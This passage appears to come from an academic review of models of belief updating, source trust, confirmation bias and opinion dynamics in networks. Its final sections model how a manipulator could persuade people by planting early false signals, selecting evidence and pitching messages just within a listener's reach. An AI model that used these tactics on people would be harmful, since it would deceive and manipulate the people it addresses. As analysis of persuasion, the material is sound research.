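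A source that repeats itself breaks the second condition. The paper *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats reports as independent when each source responds only to the fact it is reporting on, not to what other sources report. A doctor who forms one opinion and sends it three times has supplied one report. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, the man's confidence should stop at 0.60 however often she repeats it. The table shows his confidence if he makes either mistake or both.

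| Reliability he credits her with | Counts the three messages as one report | Counts them as three independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent, which is correct | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 90 per cent | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Inflated reliability makes the log-odds 5.4 times too large and repetition triples them, so the two mistakes together make them about 16 times too large. Repetition can also inflate the log-odds on its own, as the first row of the table shows. The same thing happens if two of her colleagues repeat her opinion and he takes them for independent witnesses, as biologists did with Painter's chromosome count.

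### Reliability that the listener learns

A listener's estimate of a source's reliability doesn't stay fixed over two hundred messages. When outcomes are available, the listener can revise the estimate by checking how often the source was right. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a new pregnancy test, whose makers check its results against which women turn out to be pregnant. *The emergent basis of expert trust*, a paper accepted by *Philosophy of Science*, builds on a model in which networks of agents come to recognise their experts through trial and error.

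Often a listener has no outcome to compare with a claim. A jury hears a witness on one case only, and the man will never know how he would have slept last night without the capsule. A listener can still judge a source by how plausible its claims sound. Hahn and colleagues write that if somebody tells you the Earth is flat, you should become a tiny bit more inclined to believe it and also think the speaker less reliable. This is belief-based updating of trust, in which the listener uses his existing beliefs in place of the outcome.

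The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple version, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. A source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random, as if tossing a coin. The listener doesn't know which. Suppose the man gives the supplement a 0.8 chance of working and the doctor a 0.5 chance of being reliable. She tells him that it works. To update both beliefs together, he lists the four possible situations and multiplies the probability of each by the chance that she would say this in that situation.

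| Supplement | Doctor | Probability before | Chance that she says it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Works | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Doesn't work | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't work | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.65. The supplement works in the first two rows, so his new belief is 0.60/0.65 = 0.92. The doctor is reliable in the first and third, so his new trust is 0.40/0.65 = 0.62. His trust in her has risen although he has learned nothing about her except that she agrees with him. Had he started with a belief of 0.2, the same message would have raised that belief to 0.43 and lowered his trust to 0.29.

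The general formula shows where the gain begins. With h for his belief in the claim and r for the probability that she is reliable,

new r = hr / [hr + (1 − r)/2],

which is larger than r exactly when h is above one half. A reliable source makes the claim with probability h, as far as he can tell, and a coin-tosser makes it with probability one half. Any claim he thinks more likely true than false is therefore a point in her favour.

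This step combines confirmation bias and authority bias. The man's present belief determines how much he trusts the doctor, and his trust determines how far her next message moves his belief. He is only applying Bayes' rule to two unknowns, whether the claim is true and how reliable the doctor is, though to an observer he appears to favour congenial sources and then defer to them too much. Updating this way is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about a source, provided his belief rests on independent evidence and the source did not know what he believed. If his 0.8 came from the doctor's earlier messages, he is checking her new messages against her old ones.

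In this model, a source's authority sets the starting value of r. If the doctor's white coat leads the man to put her chance of being reliable at 0.9, her claim raises his belief from 0.2 to 0.83, and his trust in her falls only to 0.78. With a starting trust of 0.5, he would have remained sceptical of the claim and his trust in her would have fallen by about two fifths. Authority therefore lets a source say implausible things without losing much trust. His initial trust is biased if fewer than nine in ten such doctors are reliable on supplements.

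The result also depends on what the listener thinks unreliable sources do. Suppose he suspects that an unreliable doctor would tell him whatever he already believed. If his belief that the supplement works is 0.8, he expects an unreliable doctor to say it works every time, and a reliable one to say so 80 per cent of the time. If the doctor then says it works, his trust in her should fall from 0.5 to 0.44. Assuming that unreliable sources toss a coin is reasonable when the source is a stranger with no interest in him, but it leaves him exposed to manipulation by anyone who knows his views.

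Listeners may also grow suspicious because a message is unusual, even when its content is believable. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) compares a relative's text asking for money with the same text from an acquaintance, which is more likely to make people suspect a scam. As an invented example, suppose a relative sends such a text with probability 0.2 when in need and 0.02 otherwise, while the probabilities for an acquaintance are 0.02 and 0.002. The likelihood ratio is 10 in both cases, so someone who is sure who is writing should respond to both in the same way. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the sender is a scammer who always asks for money, the ratio falls to about 7 for the relative and 2.5 for the acquaintance. A rule that gives each source one fixed reliability misses this difference.

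### Sources that count against themselves

Erik Olsson's model allows for more kinds of source. The listener spreads his probability over every possible reliability x from 0 to 1, where 1 means always right, 0.5 means a coin toss and 0 means always wrong. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) set out its two equations in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*. With p for the listener's belief and T for the average of his distribution over x, a message in favour of the claim gives

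new p = Tp / [Tp + (1 − T)(1 − p)],

which is Bayes' rule with T as the accuracy of the signal. The listener then multiplies the probability of each x by

xp + (1 − x)(1 − p),

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This expression is the chance that a source of reliability x would make the claim, given what he believes. It grows with x when p is above one half and shrinks with x when p is below it, so agreement again raises trust and disagreement lowers it.

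Two men hear the same source make the same claim three times. One starts with a belief of 0.9 in the claim and the other with 0.1. Both start with the mildly trusting distribution, with an average of 0.67, that von Sydow and colleagues used in their simulations.

| Messages heard | Believer's belief | Believer's trust | Sceptic's belief | Sceptic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
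| 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The first two messages raise the sceptic's belief but lower his trust in the source below one half. From then on he treats the source as more often wrong than right, so the third message lowers his belief, even though nobody has caught the source in a lie or an error. A source that wants to convert him would do better to start with claims he already accepts.

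### Objections to learning trust this way

The sceptic's reversal comes more from a shortcut in Olsson's equations than from Bayes' rule. After the first message, whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable are no longer separate questions, because if the claim is true, the source has just been right. Olsson's equations keep only the overall probabilities for each question and treat the two as unrelated when the next message arrives. If the sceptic kept track of every combination of answers, and each message were a fresh report, his belief would go from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.25 and 0.31. The believer's would reach 0.97 instead of 0.99. Both men would move towards the source's claim after every message.

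Von Sydow and colleagues accept that agents who use the equations message by message are "naive" Bayesians, whose beliefs depend on the order in which evidence arrives. An agent with fixed trust who hears one report for the claim and one against it returns to its original belief, but an agent that revises its trust does not. This order dependence makes the model doubtful as a standard of good reasoning. The model may still describe people well, since few of us can remember every message and reassess them all together each time a new one arrives.

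Using one's own beliefs to judge how far to trust a source also seems to bring little benefit. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated isolated agents that began undecided and assumed that their source was right about two thirds of the time. After ten pieces of evidence, the agents that revised their trust were about as accurate as those that never did, and slightly less accurate when the source was very good. They also failed to detect sources that were usually wrong, although Olsson's model allows for such sources. When an undecided agent starts out trusting a consistent liar, each lie agrees with the last one.

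The strategy works better for agents that already know something about the subject. When the simulated agents knew how often claims of that kind were true, revising trust gave them some advantage, though their errors often remained large. Merdes (2018) likewise reports in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the published code for a simulation of this kind, that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough. Someone who knows a lot about sleep can safely judge the doctor by whether her claims sound right, although he also has the least need for her advice.

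In Hahn and colleagues' 2024 simulations, some groups of agents that did not communicate ended with at least one member's degree of belief above 0.999 and another's below 0.001, although all began undecided and drew on evidence of the same quality. This happened only when the agents revised their trust in the evidence. Each agent leaned one way because of chance in the early evidence, then judged later evidence by that leaning. The agents had no wish to defend an opinion, so a modeller cannot infer such a wish from the same pattern in real people.

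### Whether people learn trust this way

Collins and colleagues tested both directions of the relationship between a speaker's reliability and how convincing a claim is. In their first experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was, learned who had made it, and rated it again. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. When the experiment was repeated with 79 people recruited online, reliable speakers raised the ratings by 2.23 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.73.

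Collins and colleagues take the falls as support for Olsson's model over Bovens and Hartmann's, in which an unreliable source can at worst be uninformative. A simpler explanation is that people who rate a claim with no speaker attached may imagine an ordinary, fairly sensible speaker, then lower their rating when they learn otherwise. A drug addict who recommends valium also has an obvious motive. In a separate experiment with independent and partly dependent sources, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model, so it is too early to choose between the two on this evidence.

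To test whether claims affect trust, Collins and colleagues had other people rate the speaker's reliability before and after hearing a claim. Expected claims, such as that plenty of fluids help a cough, raised the rating by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.51 in another. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12 points in the first experiment but only 0.20 in the second, a drop that could have been due to chance. The participants had no proof that the unexpected claims were false. They were judging what Collins and colleagues call a "likely track record", which people can do far more often than they can check a real track record.

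A manipulator needs the gain in trust to carry over to a new claim, and the evidence that it does is weaker. In a further experiment with 416 people, participants read an expected or an unexpected claim and then rated a neutral claim by the same speaker, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. But compared with people who read no first claim, those who read an expected one rated the neutral claim only 0.09 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Those who read an unexpected one rated it 0.56 points lower, a difference that Collins and colleagues regard as suggestive.

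On these figures, saying something implausible lowers trust in a source more than saying something obvious raises it. The rise may be smaller because everybody knows fluids help a cough, so even a poor source would say so. Agreeing with the listener on a disputed opinion they care about might raise trust more, but the experiment did not test this. A cautious modeller would use separate parameters for the rise and fall in trust and start with a small value for the rise.

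## Connecting biased agents in a network

In a network, the people the man listens to also listen to others, and perhaps to him. His doubts about the supplement can reach his friends, change what they think and come back to him as their opinions. The long-run result depends on who listens to whom as well as on how each person reacts. In some models, a network of biased agents always comes to agree. In others, the same bias splits the network into camps or makes opinions swing back and forth, and in a few, the bias helps the group find the truth. Most of these differences come from the modellers' assumptions.

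### The influence graph

Alvim and colleagues represent a society as an influence graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another shows that the first influences the second, with a strength between 0 and 1. Influence can run in only one direction, as when the man follows a doctor who has never heard of him. Dividing the strength of each arrow that reaches an agent by the total of those strengths gives trust weights that add up to 1. If the doctor's arrow has strength 0.6 and a friend's has 0.2, and nobody else influences the man, the doctor's trust weight is 0.75 and the friend's is 0.25.

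Each arrow also has its own bias function, so the man can follow the doctor blindly while discounting his brother-in-law. Writing pᵢ for agent i's belief, aᵢⱼ for its trust weight on agent j, and βᵢⱼ for its bias function towards j, the update rule is

new pᵢ = pᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ).

All the agents update at once, and any agent that would go past 0 or 1 stops there. Alvim and colleagues sort bias functions into four regions, according to how far an agent moves when the other opinion is higher than its own by x. (When the other opinion is lower, the same conditions apply with the signs reversed.)

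| Region | Pull at a disagreement of x | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malleable | x or more | Plain averaging; the sign function for fanatical followers |
| Receptive but resistant | More than 0 but less than x | The confirmation-bias function conf |
| Backfire | Less than 0, so the agent moves away | −x³ |
| Insular | 0 | An agent that ignores the source |

One network can contain all four. In an example about the claim that vaccines are unsafe, three agents start at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and three at 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The agent at 0 has the strongest possible influence on the agent at 1.0, but it backfires, so that agent stays at 1.0. The agent at 0.9 follows the agent at 1.0 fanatically. All six eventually agree that vaccines are unsafe.

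### When biased agents agree

Alvim and colleagues prove that agreement is certain under three conditions. Every agent must be able to reach every other along some chain of arrows, a property called strong connection. Every bias function must be receptive but resistant. And every bias function must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in disagreement never causes a jump in the pull. Then, whatever the starting beliefs, there is a single value v such that

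pᵢ(t) → v for every agent i, as the number of rounds t grows.

The proof tracks the highest and lowest opinions in the group. A receptive but resistant agent moves towards the opinions it hears but never all the way, so no opinion can rise above the current highest or fall below the current lowest. The highest opinion therefore never rises and the lowest never falls, so each must approach a limit.

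Suppose the highest and lowest opinions still differ. Because chains of arrows connect everybody, at least one agent with the highest opinion hears from someone with a lower one. That agent's opinion falls, and nobody with a lower opinion rises to the highest. The number of agents holding the highest opinion shrinks every round, so in a group of n agents the highest opinion must fall within n − 1 rounds.

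The proof uses continuity to rule out the possibility that the falls keep shrinking and leave the two limits apart. If the limits differed, the group would repeatedly come arbitrarily close to some arrangement of opinions whose highest and lowest values were those limits. Starting from exactly that arrangement, n − 1 more rounds would lower the highest opinion by a definite amount. By continuity, they would lower it by nearly as much from any arrangement close enough, taking the highest opinion below its own limit. That is impossible, so the limits must be equal.

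A counterexample shows how agents can fail to agree without continuity. Two agents start at 0 and 1 and listen only to each other. If their disagreement is 1/2 or less, each moves toward the other by half of it. If it is larger, each moves by only an eighth of the excess over 1/2. The excess therefore falls by a quarter every round, and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.875 and then to 0.781. The agents approach 1/4 and 3/4 but never get there. At a gap of exactly 1/2, each would move by 1/4 and they would meet at once, but just above 1/2 they hardly respond to each other.

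Bias functions from the other regions can also prevent agreement. Insular agents at 0 and 1 stay where they are. In a constructed example with the backfire function −x³, two agents at 0.2 and 0.8 who give each other a trust weight of 0.5 reach 0 and 1 in two rounds. Alvim and colleagues give an example of two malleable agents who start at 0 and 0.001 and whose disagreement grows to 1. If each agent moved by twice the disagreement, for instance, the gap would double every round and reach 1 after ten rounds.

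Plain averaging is on the edge of the malleable region, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover it. Two plain averagers who start at 0.2 and 0.8 and give their own opinions no weight will swap opinions forever. *Consensus in Models for Opinion Dynamics with Generalized-Bias* (Paz, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual remedy, which is to require some self-influence as well as strong connection. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that respond to which side a speaker is on. An agent at 0.4 hearing 0.1 and an agent at 0.7 hearing 0.4 face the same disagreement of 0.3, but only the first is hearing from its own side of 0.5. Agents that favour their own side still come to agree if their bias varies continuously and never reduces the influence of an opposing opinion to zero.

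### Two listeners and a seller

Ana and Ben, who started at 0.2 and 0.8 in the example of DeGroot's rule, can show how much difference the bias makes. Suppose that both now have the confirmation-bias function conf, with its constant δ close to 0, and that each gives equal weight to their own opinion and the other's. If the gap between them is g, each moves by half of g(1 − g), so the new gap is

g − g(1 − g) = g².

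The gap between the two people falls from 0.6 to 0.36, 0.13 and 0.017 over three rounds, and they agree at 0.5. Without the bias, they would have met at 0.5 after one round. The delay is much longer for people who start far apart. A gap of 0.99 is still above 0.5 after six rounds, then drops below 0.01 in three more.

Now a seller joins who always states 1 and listens to nobody. Ana and Ben each give a third of their weight to themselves, a third to the other and a third to the seller.

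| Round | Ana, with conf | Ben, with conf | Both, with plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Ben at first moves away from the seller, because Ana's pull on him is 0.24 and the seller's is only 0.16. Once Ana has shifted toward the seller's opinion, both approach 1. Their starting opinions, which would have determined the outcome without the seller, have no effect on where they finish.

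The second theorem of Alvim and colleagues explains why. It concerns a network's source groups, meaning strongly connected groups that nobody outside influences. A source group can be a single person, like the seller. If all the bias functions are continuous and receptive but resistant, the whole society converges to a value v if and only if every source group converges to v. A source group that has agreed on a value can therefore convert everybody else, provided no other source group disagrees. In a network with only one source group, confirmation bias of this kind changes how long convergence takes but not the final value.

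When people influence each other, the bias can change the opinion they settle on, because the theorem guarantees that they will agree but not on what value. If Ana has the bias and Ben averages plainly, they settle at about 0.40 rather than 0.5, because he gives way more than she does.

The bias matters even more when two source groups disagree. In another constructed example, a man listens to the seller, whose belief stays at 1, and to a critic, whose belief stays at 0. With plain averaging, he ends up between them, at a point set by how much he trusts each. Under conf, if his belief is p, the seller's pull is (1 − p)p and the critic's is p(1 − p). These are equal for any p, so if he trusts the two equally, he stays almost where he started. With δ at 0.0001 and a third of his weight on each of the three opinions, he drifts towards 0.5 but takes about 10,000 rounds to cover half the distance.

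If he trusts the seller slightly more than the critic, with weights of 0.35 on himself, 0.35 on the seller and 0.30 on the critic, plain averaging takes him to 0.54. Under conf, the seller's small advantage accumulates, and he goes from 0.5 to above 0.99 within about a hundred rounds. A little extra trust in an authority is therefore enough to make a listener with confirmation bias nearly certain.

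This agrees with *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Abedinzadeh and Akyol, 2026), which models networks with outside sources. Each source's influence depends on how far it is from the listener's opinions on several related topics. The paper gives conditions under which the network has a single equilibrium wherever it starts. In its examples, which include a real network of adolescents, ignoring confirmation bias can qualitatively change the conclusions about how to design the sources. A modeller who left the bias out because of the consensus theorem would risk the same mistake.

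### How long disagreement lasts

Alvim, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, had already proved a version of the consensus result for one bias function, conf with δ set to 0. They represent authority bias only as a strong arrow. They measure polarisation with an index that the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray devised. The index is highest when a population splits into two equal camps at opposite extremes, and in Alvim and colleagues' version it is zero when all opinions fall in the same fifth of the scale.

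Polarisation eventually vanishes in any strongly connected network, unless everybody starts at exactly 0 or 1. If it persists in another network, there must be a subgroup cut off from the rest or an agent that influences others more than they influence it. The seller is one, but Ana and Ben's conversion shows that such an agent doesn't always cause lasting polarisation.

Opinions partway through a simulation can also be a misleading guide to where the group will settle. In one of the 2023 simulations, an agent that strongly doubted vaccines were safe moved into the range from 0.6 to 0.8 by about the eighth round, mainly under the influence of one strong supporter. A survey in that round would have counted the agent as persuaded, but by about the twentieth round the whole group had settled between 0.2 and 0.4.

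Opinions can settle even when agents become more stubborn over time. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models agents who alternate between discussion and voting. After each vote, an agent becomes partly or fully stubborn depending on how close its opinion is to the result. In a fixed, strongly connected network, opinions always settle, but they may still differ between agents. The paper proves agreement only under an extra condition on the starting opinions.

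Disagreement in a network can last longer than anyone could practically observe, even if it eventually ends. *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases* (2025) studies agents that stubbornly favour one of two opinions while an outside force pushes them towards the other. Above a critical strength, the force quickly converts everybody. Below it, the new opinion stays confined to a fraction of the population for a long time. Near that critical strength, a slightly stronger campaign could change the result completely, even if most people had seemed immovable during a series of weaker campaigns.

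### When bias breaks the network

The consensus theorems assume that the links between agents stay in place. In *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020), agents with confirmation bias stop listening to some of the people they disagree with and give that weight to their own beliefs instead. Above some level of bias, this isolates some agents, so the network is no longer strongly connected and cannot reach consensus. More bias only removes more links. The critical level depends on the original network and the starting beliefs, so the same people might agree about sleep remedies but split over vaccines.

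This is the network version of the cut-off rule for distant opinions. The difference between a very small pull and no pull can determine whether a group ever agrees, even though it would be hard to detect from a few messages.

Strong bias also prevents consensus in *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (2025), where many simulations end with one part of the network supporting one position and the rest supporting its rival. The bias divides people more effectively when they also under-react to what they hear. Stronger bias makes opinions settle more slowly among people who respond readily, but faster among people who respond little, because the camps stop drawing each other closer.

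The effect of a bias such as stubbornness on division may depend as much on who has it as on its average strength. The survey *Opinion dynamics* describes work by Shirzadi and Zehmakan, who found that when everyone is equally stubborn, more stubbornness raises an index of polarisation and disagreement. When people differ in stubbornness, making a neutral person more stubborn can lower the index.

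### Correcting too far

If confirmation bias can divide people, correcting for it seems sensible. In *Cognitive biases can move opinion dynamics from consensus to signatures of transient chaos*, Dong and Marzen (2024) examine agents that do this by giving more credit to evidence against their current belief. The agents use the odds form of Bayes' rule, so each piece of evidence divides the odds on the claim by a number γ. In the unbiased version, γ is the same for all agents, and they all become certain of the same conclusion, which may be false.

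Confirmation bias makes γ depend on the agent's belief. In one simulation, an item divides the odds by 5.67 if the agent is below 0.5, but by 0.54 if it is above, which nearly doubles them. The same item moves one agent from 0.40 to 0.11 and another from 0.60 to 0.74. With further items they become certain of opposite conclusions. In this version the network only determines the order in which agents update, so their connections don't cause the divergence.

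An overcorrecting agent does the reverse and never settles, because it always favours evidence against its current belief. If γ is 0.176 when the agent's belief is below 0.5 and 1.86 when it is above, an agent that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.79, 0.67, 0.52 and 0.37, then jumps up again.

The behaviour became more complicated when Dong and Marzen combined overcorrection with in-group bias, under which the credit an agent gives an item also depends on whether the sender's belief is within 0.1 of its own. In some simulations of ten agents, tiny differences in the starting beliefs grew exponentially for a while, a sign of chaos. After a million updates those signs had gone, and the agents' beliefs had settled or were repeating a cycle. They therefore report evidence of transient chaos only. They also say that their values of γ have no grounding in reality.

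The result shows that overcorrecting for bias can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that trying to be fair is. An agent that removed its bias exactly would be unbiased, and the unbiased agents always reached consensus. Opinions can also fail to settle in *Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2026), but under a different rule. Its agents combine ordinary social influence with a correction that grows with the cube of their deviation from their neighbours, and two opposing camps can oscillate indefinitely.

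### Biased groups that find the truth

Agreement is a poor measure of success when there is a fact to discover. In the ambiguous-signal model in *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, only two kinds of opinion can form in the long run, and both are biased, even if people read the ambiguous signals impartially. But in the paper's simulations, a degree of partisanship can make the consensus more efficient. Philosophers of science have similarly argued that a few dogmatic scientists can stop a field from abandoning a good theory too early.

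Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, test the idea with agents who choose between two slot machines. One pays out 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. In every round, each agent plays the machine it thinks is better 1,000 times and shares the results with the group. The payout rates are so close that comparing 1,000 plays from each machine favours the better one only about 52 times in 100.

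Agents always learn from their own results. They accept somebody else's batch with probability

λᵗ,

where λ is how likely that exact result seemed to them beforehand and t is the strength of their bias. At t = 0 they accept everything. If λ is 0.1, they accept the batch 56 per cent of the time at t = 0.25 and 32 per cent at t = 0.5. Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups at each setting, up to t = 0.75, and found that groups with more bias were more likely to agree on the better machine.

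An unbiased group fails when everyone abandons the better machine after a run of bad luck. Nobody then plays it, so nobody discovers the mistake. Biased agents take longer to give up on it, and the data they keep collecting can eventually convince the others. However, groups with biased agents also take longer to reach consensus. At t = 0.75, some had still not reached it after 30,000 rounds, while every unbiased group had done so within 10,000.

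It is not clear how much of this benefit comes from the bias being one-sided, because the rule also makes agents ignore much of the evidence that fits their beliefs. Any exact result out of 1,000 plays is improbable. Even an agent that is certain a machine pays out half the time gives exactly 500 wins a probability of only about 0.025, so at t = 0.25 it accepts that result about 40% of the time. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that reduced communication also helps groups in such models, and it may account for part of the improvement here.

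The benefit also depends on agents never ignoring evidence completely. When Gabriel and O'Connor changed the rule so that agents always reject results they consider too unlikely, some groups split permanently, because agents who preferred the worse machine could dismiss all the data that might have changed their minds. As in the consensus theorems, a small chance of influence has very different long-run effects from no chance at all.

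Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024) reach a less favourable conclusion in *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates*. In their model, ten scientists debate two research programmes by looking for counterarguments, and strong arguments are harder to attack. The bias makes scientists better at finding objections to the rival programme and worse at finding objections to their own, but they judge all the arguments they know about impartially.

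In this model biased groups are worse at identifying the stronger programme, because they tend to preserve whatever view most of them held at the start. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues give a formula for how large the difference between the programmes appears to the group. As long as none of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, it simplifies to

apparent difference = true difference + 2 × bias × (share who start with programme 1 − share who start with programme 2).

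Suppose programme 1 is weaker by 0.2 on a scale of strength from 0 to 1, the bias is 0.3, and nine of the ten scientists start out supporting it. The apparent difference in strength is −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the group behaves as if the weaker programme were clearly stronger. If five scientists start on each side, the last term is zero and the group does as well as an unbiased one. A shared standard that filters out weak arguments also reduces the harm, but less than an even split does, and it helps little when the two programmes are nearly equal.

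The biased groups were also less polarised on average. They reached consensus no more often than unbiased groups, but once everybody supported the same programme, hardly anyone made arguments that might have reopened the debate. Low polarisation can therefore result from the bias, so it is a risky measure of how healthy a discussion is.

The two models differ in where the bias acts. Gabriel and O'Connor's agents resist each other's evidence, which keeps both machines in use for longer. In the debate model, a majority produces more and more arguments for its existing view, and even impartial judges end up with a one-sided collection of arguments. Starting conditions also matter. According to Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, a 2023 study by Baccini and others found that biased agents outperform unbiased ones mostly in small groups that already lean towards the truth. In a talk at LSE, the philosopher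 Kevin Zollman described another model in which biased scientists do better than unbiased ones, but small changes in their social structure can take their performance from excellent to abysmal.

In the debate model, anyone who wants the weaker programme to win would benefit greatly from recruiting supporters before the discussion begins. At a bias of 0.3, starting with nine supporters out of ten instead of five helps as much as a 0.48 increase in argument strength.

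## Describing the manipulator

The seller who always states 1 is about the simplest manipulator to model. She wants everybody to believe in the supplement, knows nothing about her listeners, can only repeat one opinion, and never runs out of messages or credibility. Real manipulators differ from her in all these respects, so a modeller has to specify what the manipulator wants, what it knows about its target, what it can do and what limits it.

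The modeller should define the manipulator's aim in terms of a quantity in the model and a time. A doctor who wants a single sale needs the man's belief to be high on one day, but one who sells by subscription needs it to last through hundreds of bad nights. Other manipulators only want doubt. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, recount how the heads of six American tobacco companies met in December 1953, after research had linked smoking to cancer, and agreed to fight science with science. They wanted to delay regulation, and a legislator who is unsure whether smoking kills is nearly as useful for that as one who denies it. A manipulator may also aim to change a trust weight first and the belief later.

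The manipulator's knowledge can range from nothing to a running estimate of the target's belief and a fitted model of how the target responds. Its powers correspond to different parts of the update rule.

| Power | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|
| Fabricating evidence | Adds signals that don't depend on the truth |
| Selecting evidence | Changes the mix of genuine signals that reach the target |
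| Timing | Changes the order of signals, which matters if present belief affects how the target reads the next one |
| Repeating | Adds copies that the target may count as new evidence, or gives an averaging rule more rounds |
| Altering trust | Changes a trust weight or a credited reliability and leaves the evidence alone |

The manipulator's limits matter as much as its powers. A target that treats every signal as independent evidence will believe anything after enough fabricated signals, so a model that lets the manipulator send an unlimited number is not very informative. Useful models limit the number of messages, restrict the manipulator to genuine facts, include competing honest sources, or reduce the target's trust in the manipulator when it is caught deceiving.

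### Planting signals early

Rabin and Schrag's misreading model shows what a manipulator can achieve with a few well-timed false signals. In a constructed example, the supplement does nothing, and the doctor reaches the man while he is still undecided. She sends him *m* false signals in its favour, and all the evidence he receives afterwards is honest. He reads her signals as she intends, because he is undecided when the first arrives and the others support what he believes by then.

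As before, the honest evidence has accuracy θ = 0.75 and the man misreads contrary signals at a rate of q = 0.5. From one signal into the false belief, he returns to 0.5 with probability 0.6. From *m* signals in, he has to make that journey *m* times over, so the probability is 0.6^m. If he never returns, he is permanently wrong. If he does, he starts again like any undecided man, with a 7/52 chance of permanent error. Therefore

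chance of permanent error = (1 − 0.6^m) + 0.6^m × 7/52.

| False signals planted | Belief when the honest evidence begins | Permanent error at q = 0.5 | Permanent error at q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 13% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 48% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 69% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 81% | 0 |

The first planted signal does the most damage, and each further one cuts his remaining chance of reaching the truth by 40 per cent. The last column stays at zero because 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.33, so every false belief eventually wears off, but the doctor can still delay him. At q = 0.25 he needs on average eight honest signals to undo each planted one, compared with two for an unbiased man. After three planted signals, he therefore needs about 24 nights of evidence to get back to 0.5, which may give the doctor enough time to sell him a bottle.

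Timing accounts for most of the effect. If the doctor arrives late, when the man has already perceived three more signals against the supplement than for it, her three false signals contradict his belief. The bias that would have protected a planted belief now protects his true one. He misreads each false signal half the time, so he perceives all three as she intends only one time in eight. His chance of permanent error is then about 2 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if she had come first.

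The manipulator may not need to invent anything. If a quarter of genuine reviews are favourable, a dozen will include three favourable ones on average, and she can send the target those first.

Planting false signals is more effective when the evidence is weak. Rabin and Schrag prove that if an agent leans even slightly the wrong way and misreads contrary signals at any rate above zero, sufficiently weak evidence makes permanent error almost certain. In one of their cases, the agent starts with a belief of 0.6 in the falsehood, signals are right 55.1 per cent of the time, and the agent misreads a third of the contrary ones. It has nearly an 80 per cent chance of never overturning the belief. Rabin and Schrag question whether people would pay attention to such weak feedback. Overlooking contrary signals instead of misreading them raises the threshold for permanent error but doesn't rule that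 error out. A man who overlooks half of them always recovers at θ = 0.75, however many false signals the doctor plants, but at θ = 0.551 he may stay wrong for ever.

Manipulators can also use timing against people who work with software. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against joint decisions by humans and AI systems, illustrates weaknesses that arise when people act in sequence, with a timing-based attack as its case study.

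### Keeping messages within reach

If the target hears opinions and discounts distant ones, the manipulator has to choose how extreme a message to send. Under conf, Alvim and colleagues' confirmation-bias function, a message shifts the target's belief most when it is about 0.5 away from that belief. A manipulator who knows the target's belief can therefore send messages about 0.5 from it in the desired direction, adjusting them as the belief shifts.

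In another constructed example, the man gives a trust weight of 0.1 to the doctor and the rest to himself. She wants to raise his belief to 0.5. The table shows how many rounds she needs.

| Target | Doctor always states 1 | Doctor stays 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Follows conf, starts at 0.02 | 41 | 20 |
| Follows conf, starts at 0.20 | 15 | 12 |
| Averages plainly, starts at 0.02 | 7 | 10 |

Moderation halves the time she needs with a firm sceptic. Her first message moves him by 0.025 if she states 0.52, but only by 0.002 if she states 1. Moderation saves little time with a milder sceptic. It loses time with a plain averager, who lacks the bias and moves further the more her message differs from his opinion, so using it on everybody would be a mistake. Once the man reaches 0.5, the two tactics become the same, because she can't state an opinion above 1.

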